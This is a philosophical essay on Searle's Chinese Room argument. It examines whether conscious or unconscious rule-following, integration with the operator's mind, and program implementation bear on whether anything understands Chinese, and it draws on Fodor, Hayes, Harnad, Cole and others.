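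The Practised and Isolated levels are unclear because the toy theory doesn't say what makes processing the person's *own*. The practised operator hears the letters and says "right" without thinking of any rule. His brain passes through the machine's two states, and in that sense the machine is part of his mental processing. But he can't tell anyone whether the number of As was odd, because "right" means nothing to him except a square on a card. At the Isolated level he isn't aware of the rule at all, and he still can't say whether the number was odd. If the prediction depended only on whether the operator was conscious of the rules, the toy theory would wrongly predict success at the Isolated level.

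The sequence of states is the same in every row, so a theory based only on that sequence would have to predict the same result throughout. (Searle's defenders make this objection to the full reply as well, arguing that the program is the same whether or not anyone is conscious of it.) To predict different results, the theory has to include how the states connect with everything else in the operator's mind.

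The small machine is easier for the operator to understand than the Chinese program. Its states are about the letters he hears, and its rules are so short that he could soon work out what the coin keeps track of. The Chinese characters are about burgers and colours, which he never encounters in connection with the characters. He could study the rule book for years and learn only which shapes go with which.

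### Awareness and integration

To find out whether awareness or integration matters, it helps to consider each without the other.

| Case | Aware of the rules | Integrated | Does the person understand the language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator with the rule book | Yes | No | No |
| A learner who applies German grammar deliberately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person in whom isolated rules for Chinese run unnoticed | No | No | Apparently not |
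| A native speaker | No | Yes | Yes |

The answers follow the integration column. The two cases in the middle are the important ones, because there the two explanations disagree.

Someone who thinks that awareness is what matters could object that the woman ordering dinner in German applies only a few rules deliberately. She already knows what the nouns refer to, and she is unaware of most of what goes on in her head when she hears German. Her case shows only that a person can be conscious of *some* of the rules and still understand.

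Block imagines More Conscious People, who are aware of the rule they use for pronouncing "ng". In a stricter case, they would be aware of every rule their brains use for English, but would otherwise perceive, remember and act as English speakers do. They would find conversation crowded with detail, but it's hard to believe they wouldn't understand it.

The philosopher Tim Crane describes an operator who starts with full awareness and low integration, then becomes more integrated. In a discussion quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crane suggests that if Searle memorised the rules and data and also began to act in the world of Chinese people, he would before long realise what the symbols mean. He wouldn't need to forget the rules first. But this operator might be learning Chinese in the ordinary way, using the memorised program as an unusually thorough phrase book. The example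 therefore shows that awareness is no obstacle to understanding, but it is weak evidence that the program produced the understanding. Crane concludes that thinking can't simply be symbol manipulation.

A person in whom isolated rules run unnoticed tests the opposite combination. Pruss (2022), in *chinese room thought experiments*, writes that he once found arguments like Searle's extremely convincing but now finds them less so. His reason is that anybody who thinks computers can understand will also think that one computer could run two processes of understanding "sandboxed" from each other, so that neither shares what the other understands. The same should then be possible in one head. If the rules for Chinese run in a man's brain with no connection to the rest of his mind, strong AI gives no reason to expect that *he* will understand Chinese, however unconscious the rules are. (Whether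 someone or something else in his head would understand it is another matter.)

Hayes has a good question for telling these cases apart. He wonders what would happen if someone asked the person with the compiled rules, in Chinese, what was in his left trouser pocket. The rules might produce a reply denying any knowledge of trousers, or his hand might move to the pocket without his knowing why. Either result would suggest that the rules were largely isolated from him. An operator at the Integrated level would feel in his pocket because he had understood the question, find his keys and say so in Chinese. He could then tell an English speaker what he had been asked.

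Premise 4 is therefore wrong if it means that strong AI predicts understanding in the operator from unconscious rules alone. The premise depends on the words "as the rules for English already do". A person's English works unconsciously, but it is also connected with what he sees, remembers and wants. A better version of the premise would say that strong AI predicts understanding in the operator if rules for Chinese run in him *and* connect with the rest of his mind as his English does. It need not mention whether he is aware of the rules.

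This correction creates a problem, because an integrated program for Chinese differs from the one in the rule book. The rule book has the operator answer that his favourite colour is blue, whatever colour he likes. If he prefers red and his Chinese is integrated, he will say red. The rules in his brain must therefore draw on his own memories and preferences, which the rule book doesn't use. So the defender can't claim that the same rules would let the operator understand Chinese if he stopped noticing them.

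Searle's rules identify characters only by shape, so no one could add these connections while the operator also remains conscious of what he is doing. To connect the question about colours with the operator's preferences, a rule would have to tell him to find his favourite colour on a chart and copy the character beside it. He would then be learning Chinese from the rule book, because a rule in English that linked the characters to his own thoughts would work like a dictionary. This is why the Chinese room combines full awareness with low integration.

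A defender of strong AI can argue that the brain doesn't have this restriction. According to the computational theory, a person's memories and preferences are formal symbols in his brain. Unconscious rules could connect Chinese characters to those symbols by shape alone, much as the rule book connects characters to one another. The operator couldn't follow such rules from a page, because he has no conscious access to the shapes of the symbols in his brain. On this view, some purely formal programs could be part of his mind only if they ran unconsciously, and his report from the room wouldn't be evidence about them. This is probably the best reason for treating the conscious case as special, but it assumes that thoughts are formal symbols in the brain, and Searle gives his reader no reason to accept that.

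Searle could answer that a conscious operator can carry out an integrated program if the program belongs to somebody else. The version with water pipes copies the brain of a native Chinese speaker, including whatever connections her Chinese has with her memories. But those connections lead to symbols for *her* memories, not to the operator's own. The same is true of the robot. Searle says that the man inside it doesn't see what comes into the robot's eyes and doesn't intend to move its arm. The camera gives the program more input but doesn't connect it to the man's own sight.

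The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a conscious rule-follower does contribute to someone else's integrated processing. A man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one by one, and surgeons put an artificial neuron beside each damaged one. Searle controls the artificial neurons from the Chinese room. When a light tells him that a neuron has received a signal, he sets some valves and switches according to a program, and the artificial neuron releases its chemicals exactly as the damaged one would have. The case raises the question of whether Otto would notice the difference.

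If Otto went on understanding English, Searle's deliberate rule-following would be part of the processing that made this possible. Searle's awareness of the rules wouldn't stop that processing from supporting Otto's understanding, but it wouldn't let Searle understand what Otto hears. Someone who already agrees with Searle may doubt that Otto would keep his understanding, so the case can't prove that awareness is irrelevant, though it does show why a defender of strong AI should think it is.

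### Clarifying strong AI or revising it

The argument still needs the addition to premise 1, that a program gives a person understanding only if the program is his own mental processing. Whether this was part of strong AI all along depends on which of Searle's definitions one uses.

Searle's 1980 article describes strong AI in several ways. One is the view that an appropriately programmed computer "really is a mind". Another is that instantiating a formal program with the right input and output is sufficient for intentionality, the property of being about something. Searle also describes strong AI as the thesis that mental processes are computational processes over formally defined elements. Ten years later, in a passage quoted in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990), he wrote that, according to strong AI, a system has mental states if it implements the right sort of program with the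 right inputs and outputs.

Premise 1 without the addition follows from the definitions that give a sufficient condition. If every system that implements the right program understands Chinese, then so does a person whose mental processing consists in running that program. The addition doesn't follow, because those definitions make no exception for a system that implements the program by reading a book. If the operator is such a system, strong AI predicts that he understands Chinese. Exempting him because the program isn't his own mental processing would revise strong AI as defined.

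The definition in terms of mental processes is more favourable to the reply. It identifies a person's thinking with computation, so we can ask which computations make up *his* thinking. The operator's thoughts about the Chinese characters are thoughts about shapes and English rules. A defender can say, without changing this definition, that strong AI should predict only the understanding that goes with those thoughts. But the definition doesn't explicitly rule out other ways of coming to understand, so even here the addition is an interpretation.

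The phrase "right inputs and outputs" could also be read to require integration. The room receives and produces the right pieces of paper. But if the system is the *man*, his inputs include what he sees and hears, and his outputs include everything he does. If he answers a Chinese note about a fire and stays in his chair, he doesn't have the outputs of someone who understands the note. Searle didn't intend the phrase to require so much, since he was discussing programs that answer questions about stories. Still, strong AI as he formulated it is a claim about programs with particular connections.

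Some defenders of the computational theory think that Searle's definitions misrepresented them. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes the philosopher Georges Rey's complaint that Searle burdens the theory with extra claims that any serious defender should reject. Rey's own version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, doesn't have to attribute thought to everything that passes the Turing test or treat language as a conversation manual. He sketches a "modest mind" that perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and its picture of the world, and translates sentences into and out of its own internal representations. An operator who matches shapes does none of this with the Chinese, although he does all of it with English. So for Rey, requiring integration would clarify the theory.

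Fodor had already rejected the unrestricted claim in his 1980 commentary on Searle. He agreed that running the same program as a creature's brain isn't enough by itself to have that creature's beliefs. He thought the symbols also need the right causal connections with the world, and that connections passing through a man in a robot's head aren't the right ones. But he thought Searle was wrong to infer from the failure of this one arrangement that no connections would work.

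Searle replied to such concessions that a critic who asks for causal relations with the outside world has admitted that thinking isn't solely a matter of manipulating formal symbols. This is a fair answer to Fodor, but it applies only partly to integration. The links between a person's Chinese and his memories, beliefs and plans could all be further computation, in which case a defender who requires them is asking for a larger program. Only the links that run through the person's senses and muscles to the outside world can't be part of any program. A defender who also requires those has given up the claim that running a program is enough, even if he still believes that most of the mind is computational.

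Searle could also point out that he took the broader claim partly from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research. They wrote in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same kind as in human beings. He also cites a paper in which Newell says that the essence of the mental is the operation of a physical symbol system. Neither statement includes a requirement that would exclude the operator. The levels-of-involvement reply can therefore show that a narrower computational theory doesn't predict that the operator understands, but it can't show that nobody ever held a view that predicts understanding in the room.

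The narrower theory still identifies understanding with a particular kind of computation and allows any material, so it isn't the empty theory Searle complained about, on which AI is whatever artificially produces cognition. A robot built from beer cans could understand Chinese if its own perception, memory and action belonged to the right program. The theory excludes the operator because the results of the Chinese processing never reach his beliefs, and this reason applies equally to the person with isolated rules. A theory that excluded the operator only because he was conscious of the rules would lack this reason. It would also imply that a computer that understood Chinese would stop understanding it when it became aware of its own program.

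## Whether the operator runs the same program

The narrower theory distinguishes the operator with the rule book from a person whose Chinese is integrated with the rest of his mind. The levels-of-involvement reply began with a bolder claim, that the *same* rules would have different results if the operator stopped being aware of them. The main objection to this claim is a dilemma. If the conscious and unconscious operators run the same program, strong AI implies the same thing about both, because it holds that the program gives understanding to whatever runs it. If how the program is run makes the difference, understanding depends on something besides the program, which is what Searle set out to prove.

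In a 2010 summary that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Searle wrote that "same implemented program" defines an equivalence class, a set whose members count as the same for some purpose. Here the members are all the systems that run a given program, whatever they are made of. A defender of strong AI who leaves the conscious operator out of this set needs a reason that has to do with programs, and the operator's awareness of the rules doesn't seem to be one.

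The psychologist Stevan Harnad made the same objection to Hayes in the debate that Hayes and colleagues published. Harnad supposes that, with practice, Searle comes to manipulate the Chinese symbols as automatically as he might drive a car while talking to a passenger. He asks what difference this could make to whether Searle is implementing the program. Harnad thinks Hayes prefers the automatic case only because a man in that state can't deny that he understands Chinese. He compares this to disqualifying a witness until he falls asleep and then attributing to him whatever one likes.

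The rules also become automatic gradually with practice, which makes the objection harder to answer. The odd-even machine, the two-state program that tracks whether the letter A has occurred an odd number of times, has four rules. Suppose the operator applies three of them automatically but still has to think about the fourth. If deliberate steps don't count as running a program, the machine isn't running yet. It will start on the day he stops thinking about the fourth rule, although the coin will move exactly as it did the day before.

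A defender can try to avoid both halves of the dilemma by denying that the conscious operator runs the program at all. The program could then still be enough for understanding, and the operator would not be a counterexample. This contradicts Searle's description of the room. In 1980 he wrote that, as far as the Chinese is concerned, he is "simply an instantiation of the computer program". In *The Failures of Computationalism* he went further and claimed that he "could implement any program you like" without understanding a word of Chinese. Fodor and Hayes thought he was wrong about this, for different reasons.

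### Fodor's condition and Searle's answer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor proposed in "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room" (1991) to define "instantiation" so that a symbol must be the *proximate* cause of its effect, with nothing in between. A Chinese character in the room has an effect only because the operator sees it, recognises its shape, finds the rule and decides to obey it. Fodor concluded that Searle's arrangement doesn't run the machine that a Chinese speaker's brain runs. He was now objecting to the man as a link between one symbol and the next, whereas in 1980 he had objected to the man in the robot's head as a link between the symbols and the world.

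Searle called Fodor's objection "perhaps the most desperate" of the criticisms of his argument. As Searle understood it, Fodor claimed that the man fails to implement the steps because he sets out to implement them. Searle found this claim extraordinary and complained that Fodor gave no argument for it.

Searle's answer works well for a procedure like long division. Someone who sets out to carry out every step and gets them all right has done long division. A knee reflex is different. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the patient's leg kicks. If she feels the tap and kicks on purpose, the same movement follows the same tap, but because she set out to do it, it isn't a reflex. So Fodor's claim isn't absurd in itself, and whether it is right depends on whether running a program is more like long division or more like the knee reflex.

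Fodor's condition makes it like the reflex, but the condition is difficult to apply. Even in an ordinary computer, no symbol is strictly the proximate cause of the next, since voltages change and transistors switch in between. Fodor could set these events aside because they belong to a lower level than the program, which doesn't specify them. But the program doesn't specify the operator's seeing and deciding either. According to the computational theory Fodor helped develop, these are computations in the operator's brain, so they too belong to a lower level. He would have to explain why a thought breaks the connection between two symbols when a voltage doesn't, so Searle's complaint about the missing argument is fair here.

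### Hayes on mechanisms

Hayes tried to provide such an argument by describing an implementation as a mechanism that enters a "slave" state when someone inserts a program, so that the program causes it to behave as the rules specify. A computer's circuits operate according to the laws of physics, without the computer reading its rules or deciding to obey them. By this definition, an abacus isn't an implementation of anything, because its beads don't move by themselves.

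Hayes compares the operator to a programmer who looks for a mistake in code by pretending to be the computer and working through the instructions on paper, noting, for example, that *x* is now 17. Hayes says that the programmer is only *simulating* a run of the program, because the code doesn't cause his actions in the way it would cause a computer's. He thinks the same of a cook who follows a recipe, and of the operator, who could always decide to take a nap before going on.

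The example of the nap did not persuade the other participants in the symposium of Hayes and colleagues. Donald Perlis, a computer scientist, pointed out that a computer's operating system can also set one program aside and work on another. A user can suspend a program with a keystroke, and nobody concludes that it wasn't running before. Harnad observed that people quit and machines break down, but while they work, both go through the same states. Block argued that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way of *becoming* a mechanism that those rules control. If the operator says "Shut up" to someone who interrupts him in English, Block would say that the implementation is defective. Hayes answered that there was never an implementation. He asked when the supposed fault occurred, since telling someone to shut up might be a sensible way for the operator to protect his memory of the Chinese.

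Hayes has a better argument, based on the purpose of the computational theory, which he thinks is the first to explain how a purely physical mechanism can respond systematically to the meanings of symbols. He gives the example of a chess-playing machine that turned out to have a small man hidden inside. The discovery explained the machine's ability only by attributing it to the man. Likewise, if a company sold a word processor that corrected grammar only when Searle was there to run it, nobody would call it a word processor in the usual sense. An account of understanding that relies on a person who already understands assumes what it is supposed to explain.

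This is a good rule for explanations, but Searle uses the operator as an exception to a generalisation, not to explain understanding. An engineer who explains how a calculator adds can't rely on a part that can already add, but a clerk can still carry out the calculator's procedure on paper. Harnad counts such a clerk as another, short-lived implementation of the calculator's program.

Hayes thinks Hilary Putnam, one of the philosophers who developed the computational theory of mind, was mistaken to say that human clerks might make up a computer. But Petters and Jung (2018), in *From the Chinese Room Argument to the Church-Turing Thesis*, recall that Turing's 1936 analysis of computation was about the steps a human "computer" takes when following a precise procedure. If a person consciously following rules isn't computing, then neither is the person in Turing's original example. Hayes could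 reply that the clerk carries out a computation without being a machine that runs a program, but he would then need to show that understanding requires such a machine.

Hayes's own condition may also allow the operator to count as an implementation. Hayes accepts a little man inside an implementation as long as a lower-level implementation can explain him away. If strong AI is true of human beings, the programs in the operator's brain explain his English, his decision to cooperate and the movements of his hand. Hayes objects that nobody can yet give a complete physical account of how a person follows rules, and that calling such a person an implementation begs the question until someone can. But whether the operator runs a program doesn't depend on how much anyone knows about him. A defender of strong AI who holds that all human thought is mechanical computation can hardly disqualify the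 operator for thinking.

### The mapping condition

A more exact account of implementation would show who is right about the operator. Philosophers usually give one in terms of a mapping from physical states to the states of the program. For each state *s* and input *x*, the program specifies the next state, δ(*s*, *x*). A physical system implements the program if there is a mapping *f* from its physical states to the program's states that preserves these transitions. That is, if the system were in a physical state *p* and received the input *x*, it would go into a state *p′* such that

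*f*(*p′*) = δ(*f*(*p*), *x*).

If the program produces outputs, the system's outputs must match in the same way.

To run a program, a system must be such that its states would change as the program specifies for every combination of state and input, including those that never occur. Otherwise far too many things would count as running a program. In 1990 Searle claimed that the wall behind his desk could count as a computer. The molecules in a wall pass through an enormous number of states, and someone could afterwards label a series of them to match any finite run of any program. But the labels would not show how the wall would have responded to a different input.

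The odd-even machine has two states and two possible letters, so the condition covers four transitions. The operator moves a coin between two squares, and the mapping takes the left square to "even" and the right square to "odd".

| State and letter | Next state | What the operator does | When it occurs in the sequence A B A A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, A | Odd | Moves the coin from left to right | First and fourth letters |
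| Even, B | Even | Leaves the coin on the left | Never |
| Odd, A | Even | Moves the coin from right to left | Third letter |
| Odd, B | Odd | Leaves the coin on the right | Second letter |

A clockwork toy could move the coin right, wait, move it left and move it right again. These are the correct moves for the sequence A B A A, but the toy can't hear the letters and would have made the same moves for B B B B, so it doesn't implement the machine. The operator, by contrast, would have left the coin where it was if the first letter had been a B. This is the transition in the second row, and it is true of him even though he never had to make it.

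Strictly speaking, the system that meets the condition is the operator together with the card and coin. Like Hayes's abacus, the coin by itself does nothing in response to an A. If the operator memorises the rules and keeps track of the squares in his head, he meets the condition without the card.

The condition doesn't require awareness, so an isolated group of neurons or an electronic circuit that switched between two states in the right way would also satisfy it. Under the mapping, the operator who thinks about each rule implements the same machine as the one in whom isolated rules run unnoticed. This supports the half of the dilemma that Fodor and Hayes wanted to avoid.

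### An operator who could refuse

The operator could put the coin in his pocket and go home. Nothing guarantees that he will make the next move, so it might seem that none of the four transitions holds for him.

But the condition is about what the operator *would* do, and he can meet it even if he is able to do otherwise. It can be true that a friend would pass the salt if someone at dinner asked her for it, even though she is free to refuse. In the same way, it can be true that a cooperative operator would move the coin if he heard an A, even though he could choose not to.

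The operator makes the right transitions only while he is awake and willing to go on, just as a computer makes them only while it has electricity, stays cool and nobody suspends the program. Each meets the condition for running the program while its circumstances are suitable, even if those circumstances may later end.

To run the program, the operator must be in some lasting state that makes him respond correctly to whichever letter comes next. One such state is having decided to obey the card until the end of his shift. This is a more exact version of Block's claim that a decision can turn someone into the right kind of mechanism. It isn't enough that the operator would make the right moves *if he followed the rules*, because that is true of anyone who can read the card, even when they aren't using it. Everybody would then be running every program they were able to follow.

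Some kinds of refusal change which program the operator is running. Suppose he has resolved to stop moving the coin once he has heard three As in a row. He still handles A B A A correctly. But after A A A the coin would be on the right, and he would leave it there if another A came, contrary to the third row of the table. He is therefore running a different machine, one with extra states for counting consecutive As. Likewise, if the operator in the Chinese room would throw away any message longer than a page, he isn't running the program in the rule book, even if every message he receives is short.

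In these cases the operator's refusal depends on the inputs that the program is supposed to handle. An invitation in English to have coffee falls outside those inputs and interrupts the program, like the keystroke that suspends a program on Perlis's computer. Hayes's nap is an interruption of this kind, so the operator could still have been running the program before he lay down.

### A program that runs another program

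Computers often run one program by means of another, which makes them a closer comparison for the operator than an abacus. In the symposium by Hayes and colleagues, Perlis compares Searle's mind to a middle level in a computer. At the bottom is microcode, the small built-in steps that make up a processor's basic instructions. Microcode carries out machine-language programs, which in turn carry out the source code that programmers write. In this comparison, Searle's brain produces his mind, which does the low-level work for the Chinese program.

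An interpreter, which carries out another program's instructions one at a time, adds a level of this kind. An interpreter for the odd-even machine could store the four transitions as a table and repeat the following cycle.

1. Read the next letter.
2. Find the row of the table for the current state and that letter.
3. Replace the current state with the next state given in that row.
4. Go back to step 1.

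The operator with the card does the same thing. A compiled version might have no table, only an instruction to flip a switch whenever an A arrives. Programmers would say that both versions run the odd-even machine. Both also satisfy the mapping condition if one compares only their states at the end of each cycle.

This is a serious problem for Fodor's condition. In the interpreter, the state "even" and the letter A lead to "odd" only through the operations of another program, which has to find the right row. If an intermediary of this kind prevented a program from running, much everyday software would never run. Fodor could reply that the interpreter is a mere mechanism, whereas the operator understands what he is doing. That difference is real, but it concerns what carries out the program, and under strong AI that is not supposed to matter.

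A more promising use of the comparison starts from the fact that interpreted programs are often cut off from the system around them. A script on a web page normally can't read the files on the user's disk, even though the browser running it may have access to them. Similarly, the operator's own memories and eyesight have no influence on the Chinese answers. But an interpreter can also run a spreadsheet macro that reads and changes the user's figures. An interpreter may run both programs, so the difference between them is integration, because what a program can affect depends on the connections its host gives it.

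The comparison also shows that a host needn't share the properties of the program it runs. When a laptop runs a program that imitates an old games console, the imitated console can crash while the laptop keeps working normally. Similarly, the operator could run the program yet lack some feature that it produces, which will matter if something other than the operator could understand Chinese.

### Whether the room can run every program

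Sprevak raises the possibility that the operator can run the program in his rule book but not the program that understanding requires. He agrees with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but he rejects the assumption that the room can run any program, and he denies that the Church–Turing thesis supports that assumption.

The thesis is about functions, which pair each input with an output but don't specify how to get from one to the other. Someone could check whether A has occurred an odd number of times by counting the As and dividing by two at the end. For the input A A A A, she passes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the odd-even machine switches between its two states. The two procedures compute the same function by different steps. If understanding Chinese depends on the steps, Searle needs more than a guarantee that the operator can produce the right answers.

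The difference affects what Searle says about parallel computers, which carry out many operations at once. Some of his critics appealed to such machines, and he replied in his 1990 article that any computation they can do in parallel can also be done one step at a time. This is true of functions, but whether it is true of programs depends on how much of the timing belongs to the program. Suppose a rule requires a hundred coins to move at once, but the operator has to move them one after another. He satisfies the mapping if it compares only the arrangements before and after the whole move, but not if the coins are supposed to influence one another while they move.

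Petters and Jung make a similar point about interactive programs. The Church–Turing thesis applies to computations that receive all their input at the start and finish by producing an output. The "batch jobs" of early computers worked this way, and Searle's original room resembles them. Modern programs receive new input at unexpected moments, and an operating system is meant to keep running without delivering a final result. Petters and Jung argue that such programs fall outside the thesis. Unlike functions, these programs also have no single most powerful model. An interactive process with a finite memory can do more than one with no memory, and one with an unlimited memory can do more still.

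Petters and Jung conclude that Searle can't generalise from his room to all programs, and that each kind of program needs separate consideration. But a person may still be able to carry out a program that falls outside the thesis. The odd-even machine takes its letters one at a time, and the operator has no trouble with it. He could also consult a clock, throw dice when a program needs random numbers, and stop what he is doing whenever a new message arrives. Petters and Jung acknowledge that the extra messages might be as meaningless to him as the original Chinese.

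Some suggest that the operator might do better, and might even come to understand the exchanges, if he could keep notes in English alongside the Chinese characters. This could well happen, but he would have worked out the meanings by studying the messages, as a code-breaker might, so it wouldn't show that running the program was enough for understanding.

To show that the conscious operator can't run the right program, a defender has to identify a feature of the program that deliberate rule-following can't reproduce. Speed and parallel processing are the best candidates. A person can deliberately follow only a few rules at a time, and slowly, while his brain runs many faster processes without his awareness. If understanding required a great many processes that influence one another as they run, a person might be able to run the program only unconsciously. The level of involvement would then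 matter, although awareness itself would neither produce nor prevent understanding.

Searle can respond in two ways. He can stipulate that the operator works as fast as he likes. He also proposed replacing the operator with a gymnasium full of people, none of whom knows Chinese, who each do part of the work at the same time. This restores the parallel processing, but each person can report only on his own share, so Searle can no longer rely on one person who runs everything and says that he understands nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland objects that the individuals' ignorance doesn't entail that the whole simulation fails to understand.

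Sprevak's objection may also be less independent of the standard replies to Searle than it seems. Filipović (2017), in *Chinese room and program identity*, argues that Sprevak can keep his conclusions only if he gives up part of his reply or adopts one of the standard ones. In any case, a gap in Searle's use of the Church–Turing thesis leaves open the possibility that some program produces understanding and that nobody could run it by hand, but it doesn't show which programs produce understanding.

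### The price of escaping the dilemma

If two operators run the same program and one understands Chinese only because he is unaware of the rules, the program isn't enough for understanding. A defender who says this has accepted Searle's negative conclusion, and strong AI as Searle defined it would be false. He hasn't accepted Searle's further view that understanding depends on the biological powers of the brain, since the other requirement might be a kind of organisation that a machine could also have.

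It might help the defender to reconsider what a program is. Melnyk (1996) argues that Searle's premise that programs are purely formal relies on a particular account of programs and of what it is for a machine to run them. Given that account, he thinks Searle's general argument is probably sound. On the alternative account he describes, there is no obvious way to combine the premise with the rest of the argument. So "the program isn't enough" may be true of programs in Searle's sense and still leave room for a computational theory based on a different sense of the word. The defender would have to adopt that theory openly, since Searle was careful to say which sense he meant.

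It is safer to deny that the two operators run the same program. The mapping condition makes precise how the rule book differs from an integrated program. When a Chinese note about a fire arrives, the integrated program requires a transition to the belief that the building is on fire. The operator with the rule book doesn't make that transition, so he isn't running that program.

Searle could add an English rule for the operator to leave the building whenever he sees those characters. The operator could obey it and walk downstairs without knowing why. But he still wouldn't believe that there was a fire, and adding the rule "believe that there is a fire" wouldn't help. People can't adopt a belief just because they are instructed to, any more than they can produce a knee reflex on purpose. A rule that translated the characters would avoid this problem, but only by teaching him Chinese.

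This gives Fodor's idea a more limited use. A person can run a program for rearranging shapes by deliberately following its rules, and Searle is right about such programs. But if some of the steps are changes in the person's own beliefs, he can't carry them out just by deciding to. The operator fails to run the integrated program because some of its transitions don't occur in him. This account needs no special rule against conscious implementers, and the odd-even machine and ordinary interpreters still count as running their programs.

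A defender who escapes in this way can no longer claim that a program for answering questions about stories is enough for understanding, so he must concede Searle's point against the strongest claims for Schank's program. He must also still assume that beliefs and preferences are computational states.

He also loses the original contrast between conscious and unconscious rules. The isolated operator is unaware of the rules, but he too lacks the transitions missing in the operator with the book. Unawareness may be necessary for a person to run some programs, if they are too fast or involve steps he can't take at will, but it doesn't make the program in the rule book one of them.

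In the remaining case, the operator does run an integrated program, because he works through a native Chinese speaker's whole program by hand. By the mapping condition, he would then be running a program that is enough for understanding, according to strong AI. The defender can't exclude him in this case by pointing to a missing transition, and has to specify who, if anyone, would understand on the strong AI view.

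## Whose understanding strong AI predicts

Suppose the operator works through the whole program of one particular woman, a native Chinese speaker. When he receives a question about her first school, he returns an answer that draws on her memories. If anyone understands the question, she or some copy of her is a better candidate than he is. Defenders of the systems reply and the virtual mind reply extend this point to every version of the room. They hold that strong AI never predicted that the operator would understand Chinese, so it doesn't matter how conscious he is of the rules.

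In the second line of his three-line argument, Searle claims that the operator could run the program without coming to understand Chinese. But to refute the two replies, he needs the stronger claim that the program could run without *anything* coming to understand Chinese. The operator's testimony can't establish this, because he can report only whether he himself understands Chinese.

The systems reply attributes the understanding of Chinese to the whole system. According to the virtual mind reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the question for AI is whether the running computer creates an understanding of Chinese, regardless of who or what has it. This reformulates strong AI, which Searle had defined as a claim about the computer. The new claim is no more modest than the original, because it still implies that the right program is enough to produce a mind.

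### Memorising the whole system

Searle answers the systems reply by imagining that the operator memorises the whole system and does all the calculations in his head, so he no longer needs the room. The operator still understands no Chinese, and Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because it is now a part of him.

The conclusion depends on the principle that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him does. Searle doesn't defend this principle, and similar ones are false of many other properties. For example, a man who weighs eighty kilos has a liver that weighs less than two. So the conclusion follows only if there is some special reason why understanding can't belong to a part without belonging to the whole person.

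In a 2002 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Copeland offers a mental counterexample. A cricketer who can't solve tensor equations may have modules in his brain that solve them whenever he catches a ball. Something in the operator's head might similarly understand Chinese although the operator doesn't. Searle would reject the example, since he denies that any part of his dog's brain does the mathematics of bouncing tennis balls. But he would then be relying on his theory of unconscious rules rather than on the simple inference that if a person doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him does.

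The philosopher Daniel Dennett attacked the reverse inference, from the parts to the whole. In a 1982 reply to Searle in The New York Review of Books, he asked which part of a man enjoys a pizza. No subsystem does, but it would be wrong to conclude that the man doesn't enjoy it. Dennett thought that anyone who concludes that a system doesn't understand Chinese because none of its subsystems does is making the same mistake about levels. His example counters an argument about the original room, in which the operator is one part among several, but not the memorised version, in which the operator is the whole system.

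Searle had another objection, which doesn't depend on parts and wholes. The only reason he could find to believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese was that the operator has a program and gives the same answers as a native speaker, but whether that is enough for understanding is the point in dispute. He added that his stomach also takes in inputs, processes them and produces outputs, so at some level of description it runs programs too. If such grounds were enough to show that the operator contains a second understander, Searle saw no principled way to deny that the stomach, heart and liver also understand.

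A defender of strong AI can answer the stomach example by pointing out that strong AI attributes understanding only to systems that run the *right* program, and a stomach wouldn't produce suitable replies to questions about hamburgers under any natural way of presenting them to it. Searle's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. If a defender cites the room's good answers to prove that the system understands, he is assuming what Searle denies. But he can use the systems reply more cautiously, to point out that the operator's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands.

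In the reflections that accompany a reprint of Searle's article, Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter object to the memorising itself. People find it hard to memorise a paragraph, but a program that could pass for a human in conversation might fill millions or billions of pages with abstract symbols, and the operator would have to recall any of them instantly. Hofstadter and Dennett think the "bits of paper" contain nearly all the understanding and the operator practically none. In their view, Searle mistakenly treats the fact that the operator is a living person as important when it is irrelevant.

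Nobody could memorise so much, but that doesn't refute the thought experiment, since philosophers regularly imagine things nobody could do. It does make the operator's report a less reliable guide to what else might be going on. Readers who try to imagine the memorised version probably picture a man reciting a few dozen rules. They have no idea what it would be like to remember a billion pages, let alone whether such a memory could support a second mind.

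Haugeland's point that Searle is only the implementer suggests that the operator is badly placed to judge whether the system understands Chinese. Boden adds that people see bean sprouts and understand English, while their brains only make this possible. When Searle sits inside the robot as its "brain" and understands English instructions, he has put a complete person where the theory requires only a mechanism. People wouldn't think to ask a processor whether it understands Chinese, but they can ask the operator, and his honest "no" seems to settle whether the system understands it.

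In the *Monadology*, the German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz similarly imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception can't belong to a machine. But a visitor to a similarly enlarged human brain would see neurons releasing chemicals and nothing that looked like understanding. The operator in the Chinese Room also sees only the parts, though he has to move them himself.

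### Answers that don't belong to the operator

Searle took his example from programs that answer questions about other people in restaurants. The philosopher David Cole, in papers from 1991 and 1994, pointed out that a real conversation would soon turn to the speaker. Someone might ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "What did you have for breakfast?" or "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers wouldn't describe the operator's height, breakfast or politics. Apart from his diligence, nothing about his character or memories would affect them.

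Cole concludes that if running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, the one who understands is someone other than the operator, with beliefs and desires that come from the program and its database. The operator's failure to understand is then what we would expect.

The difference is clearer in the robot version. If someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, it may answer that it sees an old friend, while the operator inside, asked the same question in English by telephone, may complain about the same four walls and endless instruction books. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if the robot smashed much of Tokyo while the operator obliviously followed his rules, he wouldn't be guilty of homicide, because he wouldn't be the agent who did it.

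Cole and Block apply this to the operator who has memorised everything, and say the result would resemble multiple personality, with an English speaker who knows no Chinese and a Chinese speaker who knows no English in one head. Cole thinks the Chinese speaker would be only a part of the man, so the operator wouldn't have become the system by memorising the rules. His sincere statement that he doesn't understand Chinese would be true, but it would come from the English speaker, and strong AI predicts understanding in the Chinese speaker.

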